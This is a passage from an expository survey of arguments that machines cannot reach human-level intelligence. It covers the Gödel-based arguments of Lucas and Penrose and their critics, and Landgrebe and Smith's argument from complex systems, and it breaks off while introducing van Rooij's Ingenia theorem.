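Turing anticipated part of the dispute in 1950, when he pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who outwits one machine has not outwitted all machines at once. Lucas replied that he needs to beat only whichever machine his opponent proposes as a model of the mind. This answers Turing's second point but not the one about human error. If people are fallible, a machine that matches them may be fallible as well, and Gödel's theorem places no limit on what an inconsistent machine can produce. In standard logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, including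 its own Gödel sentence.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people reject contradictions when they notice them. He thought human inconsistencies were like a machine's occasional malfunctions rather than its normal operation.

People can rely on inconsistent principles for a long time without asserting every statement. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in ordinary ways of thinking and turned out to be contradictory. He says that people would correct such a mistake once they found it, and that they must assume they are consistent if they are to think at all. Neither point shows that they know no contradiction remains. A machine could also be programmed to correct its mistakes. Lucas replies that a self-correcting machine would still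 have a Gödel sentence, but this again assumes that the corrected system is consistent.

The same difficulty affects recent versions of the argument. In 2026 Guerzhoy noted that critics sometimes use Gödel's theorems against language models. These models produce false and contradictory statements, so their output as a whole is not a consistent formal system. A critic would have to apply the theorems to an idealised, error-free version of the model and show that people could know that this version is consistent.

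### Penrose's argument from mathematical proof

Penrose's 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind* tried to rule out the possibility that mathematicians follow an algorithm they cannot understand. In outline, he argued that:

1. If mathematicians followed an algorithm that they could know to be sound, they could recognise the truth of its Gödel sentence, which the algorithm cannot establish.
2. Any algorithm that captured their reasoning would therefore have to be too obscure for them to know that it was sound.
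3. But mathematicians do not accept results on the authority of obscure rules. They break a proof down into steps that are simple and obvious.
4. Mathematicians therefore do not follow an algorithm.

Premise 2 is consistent with premise 3. Every step of a proof may be obvious to a mathematician even though the brain process that makes it seem obvious is too complicated for anyone to check.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose defended the argument at much greater length. He first concluded that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they can know to be sound. Replying to nine reviews of the book, Penrose (1996) observed that none of the reviewers disputed this. Mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. He argued against this possibility by supposing that the algorithm consists of axioms and rules. Mathematicians should then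 be able to see, he reasoned, that each axiom is true and each rule is valid, and so that the whole system is sound.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, objected that the algorithm might be a simulation of an entire brain rather than anything like a textbook system. The simulation would take a statement as input and eventually output "yes" or "no". A theorem by the logician William Craig guarantees that an equivalent system of axioms and rules exists, but its rules might be about as complicated as the simulation itself. Mathematicians could therefore reason soundly without being able to verify that the underlying rules are sound.

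They might discover their algorithm by studying the brain. Chalmers replies that they would then be using outside evidence. Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving its own consistency with its own resources, but it doesn't rule out learning of that consistency from outside evidence.

Penrose accepted that it was logically possible for mathematicians to be following a sound algorithm without being able to recognise its soundness, but he thought this far-fetched. Mathematicians can establish some statements that cannot be proved from the usual axioms of set theory, and he could not see how natural selection would have produced an algorithm for this when our remote ancestors had no use for it. He suggested that evolution had instead favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But a general capacity might itself be computational, so Penrose needs a further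 argument to show that it is not.

Penrose also pointed out that AI researchers would know the procedures they used to build a mathematical robot, even if the finished robot were unimaginably complicated. But someone can know how a robot was built without knowing whether its conclusions are sound.

Feferman's objections to the logic of *Shadows of the Mind* are mostly about details. For example, Penrose wrote that adding a Gödel sentence to a consistent system always leaves it consistent. Feferman disproved this with an example about Peano arithmetic. Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agreed that the mistakes did not by themselves undermine the main argument.

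Feferman criticises Penrose's argument but shares some of his doubts about machines. He considers a computational model of the mind extremely implausible because mathematicians find proofs through insight and experience, not mechanical search. But he thinks Gödel's theorem adds nothing to the case against such a model. He also reports that all the mathematics used in science can apparently be formalised in a system that logicians can justify by reducing it to Peano arithmetic. If so, a machine restricted to one fixed formal system could in principle prove the mathematics that scientists need.

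### Penrose's new argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to inspect an algorithm and see that it is sound. Chalmers thought that most commentators had missed it, and considered it much more interesting than the others. In Penrose's restatement, "I am F" means that the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof available to humans. A mathematician then reasons as follows:

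1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the added statement "I am F". On the present supposition that statement is true, so F′ is also sound.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. I reached this conclusion using my own methods and the assumption that I am F. Since F′ contains both, F′ can reach it too.
5. But if F′ is sound, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

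The same reasoning applies to any other formal system in place of F. If it works, no formal system captures human mathematical ability.

Chalmers saw no immediate way to refute the argument but came to doubt step 2, where the mathematician claims to know that her own methods are sound. He argued that this claim leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that she is a formal system. Daryl McCullough, another reviewer, had suggested the idea, which adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb.

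Consider any reasoner, human or machine, who knows basic arithmetic. Write B(A) for "the reasoner believes A", where beliefs are the statements that the reasoner holds to be beyond doubt. Chalmers makes four assumptions:

1. If the reasoner can establish A, the reasoner can also establish B(A).
2. The reasoner knows that her beliefs include their simple logical consequences. If B(A) and B(A implies C), then B(C).
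3. The reasoner knows that if B(A), then B(B(A)).
4. The reasoner can establish that she does not believe a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

Gödel's method of diagonalising also works for beliefs. It produces a sentence S that the reasoner can show to be equivalent to "I do not believe S". In a slightly shortened form, the derivation then runs:

- Suppose that the reasoner believes S. By assumption 3, she believes that she believes S. She also believes what S implies, which is that she does not believe S. Her beliefs are therefore contradictory and, by assumption 2, include 0 = 1. The reasoner can follow all of this, so she can establish "if I believe S, then I believe 0 = 1".
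- By assumption 4, she can establish that she does not believe 0 = 1. She can therefore establish that she does not believe S.
- This is equivalent to S, so she has established S.
- By assumption 1, she can now establish that she believes S, and therefore that she believes 0 = 1. This contradicts assumption 4.

No step in deriving the contradiction requires the reasoner to follow an algorithm, so Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption. The first three assumptions seem harmless, so Chalmers rejects the assumption that the reasoner knows beyond doubt that she is consistent. On this view, people may be perfectly sound but cannot be certain of it.

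Penrose replied that a reasoner can safely trust herself if she limits the kinds of statement she gives verdicts on. He imagined a reasoner who gives verdicts only on statements that a particular computation never stops, and who is always right about them. (A Gödel sentence can be put in this form, because it is equivalent to the claim that a computer searching for its proof would never find one.) The reasoner may also reflect privately on other matters, including the fact that all her verdicts are true. Chalmers's sentence S is about her beliefs, and since no computer could reproduce them, S is not a statement about a computation. She never has to give a verdict on it, so the contradiction does not arise. Penrose compared this restriction to the way mathematicians avoid paradox by not reasoning about the set of all sets.

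This reply shows that self-trust need not always lead to contradiction. But Penrose stipulated that the believer is always right about problems no computer can solve in general, and whether humans have this ability is the point in dispute. In his new argument, the reasoner also reaches a verdict about a Gödel sentence by privately reflecting that she is sound. If such reflections can be mistaken, so can the verdict. A computer programmed to trust itself in the same way could follow the same steps and wrongly conclude that it was not a computer.

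Logicians have since tried to state the new argument formally. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that it needs notions of truth and provability that can apply to statements about truth and provability. Without careful restrictions, such notions lead to paradoxes like "this sentence is false". According to *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. The paper constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy yields a sound argument, but rejects that argument as implausible because it relies on a pathological feature. Gödel reportedly thought that solving paradoxes of this kind might lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine, so the logical problem may be more than a technicality.

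### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some diophantine problems, which concern whole-number solutions to equations, are absolutely unsolvable. "Absolutely unsolvable" means that no proof the human mind could ever conceive would settle the problem.

*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), the first part of Koellner's study, defines the question precisely. The mind can be mechanised if an idealised human mind has the same mathematical outputs as some idealised finite machine. An idealised mind makes no mistakes and never runs out of time or memory.

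Suppose some machine has the same outputs as the idealised mind. The mind is sound, so the machine is sound too, and there is a true Gödel sentence that the machine cannot prove. The mind cannot prove that sentence either, nor can it prove the sentence's negation, which is false. Therefore, either no machine matches the idealised mind, or some mathematical problem is absolutely unsolvable.

This argument does not show which possibility is true. Lucas and Penrose claim that the theorems establish the first, but they would need another reason to reject the second. Penrose recalls that, before he learned the details of Gödel's theorem, he was disturbed by the thought that some mathematical truths might be beyond human reason. He was pleased to find that the theorem did not imply this, but it does not rule it out either. Koellner proved Gödel's "either–or" statement in DTK, a formal system that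 has the self-applicable notions Penrose's new argument needs.

The logician George Boolos, whom Feferman quotes, was even more cautious. He pointed out that it is not obvious what it means to say a human mind is a finite machine, or how a machine would have to represent a mind. A theorem about what a machine can print does not settle either question.

The idealisation also separates Gödel's question from the prospects for AI. Real people prove only a finite number of theorems before they die. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that a person's total output is finite, so some computer program could produce it. Penrose objected that a program with stored answers to every possible conversation would need exponentially more memory than the person. Whoever wrote the answers would also have to understand the questions.

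Penrose is right that a list of stored answers is not a practical way to build an intelligent machine. But Maudlin's point shows that a difference between idealised minds and idealised machines need not appear in anything a real person does. To rule out a human-level machine, Penrose would have to show that computers fail at tasks people actually perform.

### Noncomputable physics in the brain

Penrose believes that minds can do what machines cannot, and that the difference has a physical cause. If the brain does something no computer can do, and the brain obeys the laws of physics, then some physical process must be impossible to simulate on a computer. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a conventional computer can simulate it given enough time and memory. Penrose therefore proposes a new theory that would unite quantum physics with the physics of everyday objects and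 would be noncomputable. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff developed a model of how the brain might use such physics in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. When the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland criticised the model, Penrose and Hameroff published a defence of its physics and biology.

Penrose acknowledges that nobody has discovered the new theory. Even if physicists found it, no single experiment could show directly that nature is noncomputable. They would have to test the theory's other predictions and infer that nature is noncomputable because the theory is. Penrose compares this to the way physicists concluded that Newtonian physics is deterministic.

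Chalmers thinks that someone who rejects the Gödel arguments has little reason to accept either noncomputable physics or an essential role for quantum processes in thought. Penrose says he has strong independent reasons for both. Chalmers also argues that quantum processes in microtubules do no more to explain consciousness than computation does.

More importantly, the proposal would not make artificial intelligence impossible even if it were correct. As Chalmers pointed out in 2010, engineers might build a device that uses the same noncomputable processes as the brain. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), the computer scientist John McCarthy describes Penrose's position as the claim that nobody can construct an artificial mind *without* new physics, which leaves room for such a device.

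The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord raised a related objection in the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's article. He argued that humans can compute more than any Turing machine, while AI cannot, and that no ordinary computer could create a machine more powerful than a Turing machine. Chalmers replied that the last claim holds only for a computer limited to its own resources and to digital inputs and outputs. A computer that could observe and manipulate noncomputable processes in nature might use them to build a more powerful machine. He added that a Turing machine's limits allow an enormous range of intelligence. If humans do not exceed those limits, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all fall within them, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the top of that range.

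If Penrose is right, however, a brain emulation on an ordinary computer might fail no matter how detailed it was. Engineers would first need to discover the new physics and learn to control it. Chalmers doesn't specifically allow for that in his forecast of human-level AI within centuries.

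## Can the brain be modelled well enough to run on a computer?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever model the brain well enough to give a computer human-level intelligence. They appeal to the limits of human mathematics, whereas Penrose appeals to undiscovered physics. Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI software company. Smith is a philosopher who has applied philosophical methods to data engineering.

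### The argument from complexity

An anonymous reviewer condensed the book's argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a finalist in that blog's annual contest. In outline:

1. To build human-level intelligence, engineers would have to emulate in software the kind of system that produces it in humans.
2. That system is complex.
3. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that would let a computer emulate it.
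4. Therefore no computer can have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", their term for systems whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations. A clock is a logic system. So is any computer program, however complicated, because it only carries out the mathematics that its programmers or a training process put into it. The weather, an economy and a living organism are complex systems.

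In their 2019 paper on conversation, Landgrebe and Smith call a model adequate if it can describe, explain or predict what it represents, and they treat prediction as the most useful of these. Their 2022 book requires models that are "adequate and synoptic". In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, published in the journal *Dialectica* in 2023, the philosopher Jonathan Simon says that such a model makes predictions accurate enough for the task at hand. The accuracy required therefore depends on the task, and forecasting exactly what a particular person will say next is much harder than giving that person a sensible answer.

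Their definition of AGI is close to the usual one. As Astral Codex Ten quotes it, an AGI is at least as intelligent as humans, or copes with the problems of the human world about as well as humans do. They also distinguish two aspects of intelligence. Primal intelligence, which humans share with other higher animals, allows learning and adaptation to new situations. Only humans have objectifying intelligence, which lets them step back from their surroundings and consider themselves and other things as objects with properties and causal powers.

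In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately, without preparation, to processes that nobody can model. This is stricter than the definition of AGI, because it concerns how a system acquired its ability as well as what it can do. A machine that coped with the human world only after long training would meet the definition of AGI, but a critic could still deny that it was intelligent. People also have some preparation, from evolution and childhood.

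### Seven properties of complex systems

Simon summarises the seven properties of complex systems that the book lists. The table gives each property and the difficulty it creates for writing equations or training a program on data.

| Property | Meaning | Difficulty for a modeller |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts join and leave the system, and new kinds of part appear | Equations usually have a fixed list of variables, and old data contain nothing about new parts |
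| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part affect each other in different ways, and their roles can change | No single law covers every pair of parts, as the law of gravity does for planets |
| Force overlay | All four of the basic physical forces act at once | Nobody can calculate their combined effect exactly |
| Non-ergodicity | Averaging over the system's possible states does not show what it will do over time | A sample of past behaviour may not represent future behaviour |
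| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | The simple statistics of systems in equilibrium do not apply |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting | Nobody can study the system in isolation, and examples from one setting may mislead in another |
| Chaos | Tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones | Small errors of measurement soon ruin a forecast |

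Cells illustrate Landgrebe and Smith's point. In Newton's mechanics, masses and velocities are enough to work out how bodies interact. But in a cell, a protein, the enzyme that modifies it and the molecule that supplies the energy have different roles, so a modeller needs a separate account of each.

Landgrebe and Smith count a system as complex if it has any one of these properties. This makes it easy to show that the brain is complex, but harder to show that nobody can model complex systems, because simple equations can describe some chaotic or non-ergodic systems. Rapaport notices the opposite problem in another passage of the book, where Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can model complex systems in a way that yields predictions reliable enough for technology. If that is part of what "complex" means, the third premise is true almost by definition, and they would have to show separately that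 the brain is complex in this sense.

Some of the properties may not apply to the brain. Simon points out that neuroscientists disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is. It may instead operate at or near a critical point, on the border between order and disorder.

### Non-ergodic processes and machine learning

Landgrebe and Smith rely on non-ergodicity more than the other six properties when they discuss machine learning. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories, so watching one history for long enough shows what is typical. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages can differ.

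They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often ends each pair of rounds with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had before, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about half a percent of her starting money, while a few very lucky players raise the average to about 131 times the starting amount.

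A learning program faces a related difficulty. Suppose that engineers train a program *f* on *n* examples, each consisting of an input *x* and the right answer *y*. A formula ℓ gives a penalty for each wrong answer. During training, the program's average penalty is

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

The engineers care about the average penalty over all the cases the program will meet in use. The average penalty in training is a good guide to this only if the examples and the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as common in one as in the other. At a seminar he gave with Landgrebe, Smith said that the training examples must vary about as much as the cases the program will face, according to *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by the Swiss university USI. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this is impossible for the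 human mind and for language, because people keep producing behaviour that no earlier sample contains.

Saba's largely favourable review, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), gives a good example of the problem. Engineers might train self-driving cars on records of today's traffic. If many such cars were then on the roads, their combined behaviour could change traffic patterns so that the records no longer described them.

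This is a real problem in machine learning, but it does not follow from non-ergodicity alone. Suppose each person receives a coin at birth, and half the coins have two heads while the other half have two tails. Across the population, half of all tosses are heads, but each person's tosses are all the same. This process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition. Yet it does not change over time, and a program trained on many people's tosses could predict the rest of a person's tosses after seeing one. Peters's gamble is also non-ergodic, and one line of arithmetic describes it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is simple but deny that real complex systems are so regular. To rule out machine learning, however, they have to show that human behaviour changes in ways no program could learn to handle, and the mathematics of ergodicity does not show this.

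Their conclusion also does not follow from their formula. When the distribution changes, low error in training no longer guarantees low error in use, but the program may still do well if what it learned also holds in the new cases. For example, a child who learns to add with apples can add oranges. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith ask whether learning systems could acquire models that stay reliable while conditions keep changing. They "remain confident" that the answer is no, which is a prediction rather than a proof.

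### The argument from conversation

Landgrebe and Smith had already applied this reasoning to conversation in their 2019 paper, which builds on Turing's idea of judging a machine's intelligence by its ability to converse. They argue that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in conversation, so no program can converse as people do. They also argue that AGI requires this ability, even in a machine that does physical work. A robot that moves goods around a building must understand instructions and warnings, and a program that processes insurance claims must understand what customers write.

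Their test is stricter than one based on typed messages. The machine must talk aloud, for any length of time, with a person it can see, and it must sometimes take the initiative. The person must be able to pursue her own aims without making the special effort people make when dealing with a machine.

Much of the difficulty comes from what speakers leave unsaid. Landgrebe and Smith give the sentence "The salmon caught the smelt because it was quick", then add that the otter caught *it* because it was slow. On their reading, "it" means the salmon throughout, although the salmon is quick in one sentence and slow in the other. A listener works this out from some knowledge of how the animals hunt. Pauses are also hard to interpret, because a silence may mean that the other person is thinking, is offended or wants to end the conversation, and what counts as a long pause differs between a cocktail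 party and a memorial dinner.

The conversation also changes as it goes on. Landgrebe and Smith imagine that Mary says something in the seventh exchange that makes sense only given the third. Her remark reminds Jack of an experience she has never heard about, and his reply, made with that experience in mind, surprises her even though it makes perfect sense to him.

They then consider the available kinds of model and reject each one:

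- **Differential equations** describe how quantities change together, as when heat spreads through a metal bar. Conversation involves too many variables, and nobody knows the equations that connect them.
- **Models of random processes** need simplifying assumptions. In Brownian motion, for example, each change must be independent of earlier changes, and the statistics must stay the same over time. Neither is true of conversation.
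- **Hidden Markov models** assume that the next state depends only on the current one, with probabilities that never change. Mary's remark depends on something from four exchanges earlier.
- **Neural networks** do well at forecasting road traffic or electricity use, where the data are plentiful and patterns repeat. Conversations vary as much as human life does, and a transcript leaves out how each speaker understood the other.
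- **Reinforcement learning** improves a program by scoring its attempts. A computer can score a game of Go automatically, but nobody can define a score for conversation in general. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce used the number of turns in a conversation, which is a poor measure of how good it is.

The objection to Markov models is weaker than it looks, because treating the whole conversation so far as the current state restores the Markov property. The model becomes much larger, but it can then take earlier exchanges into account. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) describes how language models built on the transformer, a type of neural network, relate distant positions in a text to each other.

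Jack's private memory is a greater difficulty, since no transcript contains it. But this only prevents a machine from predicting what *Jack* will say. A machine in a conversation has to produce a good reply of its own, and many different replies may be good. Landgrebe and Smith partly recognise this when they say people do not need to predict their own next remark, because they decide what to say. They think a machine has to predict instead, since it has no intentions or life experience to guide it. This may explain why conversation would be hard for a machine, but it does not prove that training could never make its replies good enough.

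Landgrebe and Smith's comparison between conversation and radioactive decay has the same weakness. They write that a remark, like the decay of an atom, can be unrelated to what came before. If remarks were like this, people could not converse either. Physicists cannot predict when a particular atom will decay, but they can predict very accurately how quickly a large number of atoms will. Elsewhere in the paper, Landgrebe and Smith use radioactive decay as an example of something that differential equations describe well.

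The paper appeared three years before ChatGPT, but its authors maintain that later language models do not affect the argument.

### Chaos and prediction

A very simple chaotic system shows the difference between predicting one event and describing what usually happens. The system starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeats the calculation. If *x* starts at 0.3, the next values are 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and so on, without settling down.

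Suppose someone measures the starting number with an error of 10⁻¹⁰. The error roughly doubles at each step, so it is about 10⁻⁷ after 10 steps, 10⁻⁴ after 20 and 0.1 after 30. After about 33 steps it is almost as large as the range from 0 to 1, and the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting number to ten more decimal places would add only 33 steps.

To see why, let *x* = sin²θ, which is possible for any *x* between 0 and 1. Then 4*x*(1 − *x*) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it.

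The same substitution gives the long-run statistics. For almost every starting number, the repeated doubling spreads the angles evenly around the circle, so the fraction of results below any value *a* is (2/π) arcsin √*a*. About 20% of the results fall below 0.1, about 20% above 0.9, and only about 13% between 0.4 and 0.6. A calculation that starts from the wrong number soon produces the wrong sequence, but its long-run proportions are still right. This is an instance of the theorem George Birkhoff proved in 1931, which Landgrebe and Smith cite in their account of ergodic systems.

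Rapaport quotes a passage from their book which says that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". In this example, the forecast does deviate exponentially, but the proportions do not. Rapaport takes the passage to suggest that complete models of complex systems might be intractable, but a calculation whose errors grow exponentially need not take exponentially long. In this example, each further step of accurate forecasting needs only about one more binary digit in the starting number.

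Someone who wants to predict what a particular person will do next month faces the same problem as the forecaster. An engineer who wants a machine that reasons about as well as people do needs something more like the proportions, since the machine can think well without having the same thoughts as any actual person. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise accepted that an emulation would not match its original moment by moment.

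The example is far simpler than a brain, though. It has one variable, a known rule that never changes, and long-run averages that are the same for almost every starting number. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone will ever find such a rule for the brain, or that one fixed rule would be enough. The example shows that chaos alone does not prevent anyone from reproducing a system's typical behaviour, but it does not show how to model the brain.

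### Does a machine have to copy a brain?

Simon uses hurricanes to make a similar distinction. Meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, though perhaps nobody can build one that predicts, to the minute, when a particular hurricane will reach land. A person who hopes to live on as a computer program might need a copy of her own brain, but someone building AGI needs only a system with human-level intelligence, which might be less complex than a human being.

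Rapaport disputes the premise that engineers must emulate the brain, since a simulation that produces the same results by other means might be enough. For example, two programs can sort a list into the same order by different methods. He argues that most AI researchers want to reproduce what the brain does and don't need to reproduce how it does it. He borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a balloonist does not apply the laws of mechanics to every atom of gas in the balloon. Describing every atom would give the balloonist far more information than needed, and most of it would get in the way.

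Rapaport adds that a mind has to leave things out. He cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that anyone who tried to consider every detail of a situation could not act. Animals' senses likewise pick out a few useful signals and ignore the rest. If people manage with incomplete models of the world, a machine might too.

Landgrebe and Smith replied to Rapaport and Simon in 2024, in a symposium on the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*. They denied that their argument requires a perfect emulation. They said that nobody knows how to model intelligence at any level of exactness, or can even explain how a foraging parrot solves a problem it has never met before. They also rejected Rapaport's suggestion that turbulence has nothing to do with thought, arguing that blood flow in the brain is turbulent and that electrical activity there has similar features.

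This reply answers the charge of perfectionism but leaves Landgrebe and Smith with more to prove. They accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and give language models' mostly correct syntax as an example. In 2023 they compared a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, but weather forecasts are useful and have improved. To rule out human-level machines, they need a reason why partial models must always fall short of human performance, and the fact that nobody can yet explain a parrot's behaviour does not provide one. Turbulence matters only if the brain's abilities depend on the details of individual eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom left a similar question open when they asked whether details below some level stop affecting behaviour.

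Astral Codex Ten raises a more general possibility, based on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. This principle, proposed by the physicist David Deutsch, says that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. If the principle is true and the brain is such a system, a powerful enough computer, possibly a quantum computer, could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture and that it applies only once someone has the equations and the starting conditions. For a brain, this would mean specifying the quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody can measure all of that. The reply is convincing against attempts to copy a brain particle by particle, but it is weaker against approaches that use a coarser model or don't copy a brain at all.

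They add that even an exact simulation of a brain could not predict an open, changing environment. The brain cannot do this either, and an exact simulation would cope with the environment as well as the original did, which is all that human-level intelligence requires.

In his symposium paper, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), Simon identifies a second argument in Landgrebe and Smith's *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021). It holds that people cope with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, but that computers could do so only with adequate models of them, which are impossible. Simon objects that "cope" has to mean the same thing for people as for machines. If it means doing as well as someone with an adequate model would, then people do not cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes. If it means getting by with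 flawed approximations, then a computer might cope too, since computer models are already among the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

In their reply, Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the coping argument has this flaw but denied that the book makes that argument. They said the mistake was to think of the human mind as any kind of computer. However, their definition of AGI lets a machine qualify by coping about as well as humans do, so Simon's question about what coping requires still applies to the book.

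### Could new mathematics model the brain?

Even if engineers did need an adequate model of the brain, future mathematicians might develop one. Rapaport's main objection is that the book shows only what is impossible with current mathematics. Saba has the same reservation, remarking that "never" is a very long time, though he finds most of the argument compelling and calls the book perhaps the strongest case yet against AGI. Astral Codex Ten also considers it an open question whether some mathematics could fully model complex systems, and concludes that the book's very strong conclusions rest on "strong but leaky propositions".

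The book anticipates this objection. According to Rapaport, it accepts that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but says that modelling complex systems would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus. It cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities for the view that no such advance will come. Rapaport replies that the opinion of two great physicists is not proof, and that early humans could not have imagined calculus either.

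Landgrebe and Smith have since given another reason. They say that human mathematical ability has a biological basis and can describe only regularities, whereas complex systems behave irregularly. In their 2026 paper, they write that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes. This is a claim about mathematicians' abilities, which evidence from psychology or the history of mathematics might support or count against. It is not a theorem, so Rapaport's objection still stands.

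The same difficulty affects their comparison between AGI and a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can reject any design for a perpetual motion machine without examining it, because the laws of thermodynamics apply to every machine. Landgrebe and Smith also appeal to thermodynamics, which they say limits what anyone can model, but nobody has derived from its laws that a machine cannot think. Rapaport quotes the AGI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who rejected the comparison in 2007, writing that physical laws strongly imply that perpetual motion is impossible, while all known science suggests that AGI is possible, though very difficult. Human brains are also intelligent and obey the laws of thermodynamics, whereas nature contains no perpetual motion machines.

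Simon doubts the mathematical claim because approximations can be good enough in practice. Nobody has an exact general solution for the motion of three bodies under gravity, yet NASA hit an asteroid with its DART spacecraft and brought back a sample of another with OSIRIS-REx. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the solar system is unusually regular, since they describe it as a natural system that behaves almost like a logic system. Simon's examples show that a model can work without an exact solution, but they do not show that good approximations exist for brains.

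### Building what nobody can model

Saba's other reservation is that people can build systems whose behaviour they cannot model. For example, a programmer can use the programming language LISP to write a program that rewrites itself as it runs. No general method can predict what every such program will do, because such a method would solve the halting problem, yet the programs run on ordinary computers. The text of such a program describes it completely, so in one sense the programmer does have a model of it. But she may have no way of predicting its behaviour except by running it, and the book requires a model that predicts behaviour.

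Replying to a similar suggestion in the symposium, Landgrebe and Smith said that engineers can build a device to meet a set of requirements only if a mathematical model lets them predict that it will. In the same reply, however, they accepted that engineers can test machines without such a model, and said that no mathematical model describes how friction slows a car or aeroplane tyre. Manufacturers build tyres anyway and test how well they work. If testing is enough for tyres, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why it could not be enough for an intelligent machine.

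Developers already build neural networks without writing down the equations that the networks end up using. Landgrebe and Smith call these equations "implicit" mathematics, because training produces them from data and no mathematician works them out. They still count the result as a mathematical model and think it has the limits they attribute to all training on past examples. This makes their argument about changing distributions more important than their argument about equations, since engineers might never need the equations.

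A defender of the book might say that a system must itself be complex to be intelligent, and that no computer program is. Simon replies that programs can have many of the seven properties. In John Conway's Game of Life, a simulation, simple rules for switching squares on a grid on or off produce very complex patterns. A neural network's parameters change throughout its training, sometimes chaotically. Training can also be non-ergodic, meaning that it gets stuck in one region of possible settings and never reaches the others. Simon also mentions neural organoids, small clusters of living brain cells that researchers can program. Landgrebe and Smith answered that a logic system whose output resembles that of a complex system is still a logic system. They apply this to ChatGPT, whose output resembles a person's. But if AGI is defined by how well a machine copes with problems, its output is what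 matters.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the argument from complexity might support a different conclusion, that the difficulty of modelling complex systems may prevent people from ever proving that an intelligent machine is safe. It may not prevent them from building one, because people often build things they do not understand.

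## Is human behaviour too hard to learn from data?

Landgrebe and Smith predict that training on data will never give a machine human-level intelligence, but they do not prove it. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have a proof. Their Ingenia theorem concerns an engineer who tries to produce human-like behaviour by learning from examples of it. They conclude that this is intractable, meaning that nobody could do it in a practical amount of time, even with perfect data and the best possible learning method. Critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute whether it applies to human behaviour.

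### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia is a fictional engineer who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Van Rooij and colleagues give her much better conditions than real engineers have:

- She can keep collecting examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias.
- She can use any learning method at no cost, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
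- A program that does what she wants exists. Van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that human thought is a computation, and they allow that it may be a fast one.
- Her method may fail most of the time. When it works, the resulting program needs to be only slightly more human-like than one that picks its behaviour at random.

Real engineers train their systems largely on material from the internet, often without knowing who produced it or in what situation. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore treat Ingenia's task as easier than the real one, and argue that if she cannot succeed, real engineers cannot either.

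They call her task AI-by-Learning. Ingenia receives a number *K* and a way of drawing examples from a distribution *D*. She must find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, that with probability at least δ(*n*) satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that, in a randomly chosen situation, the program does something a human might do. On the right, |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the probability of doing so by chance.

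| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *D* | How likely each pair of situation and behaviour is among humans |
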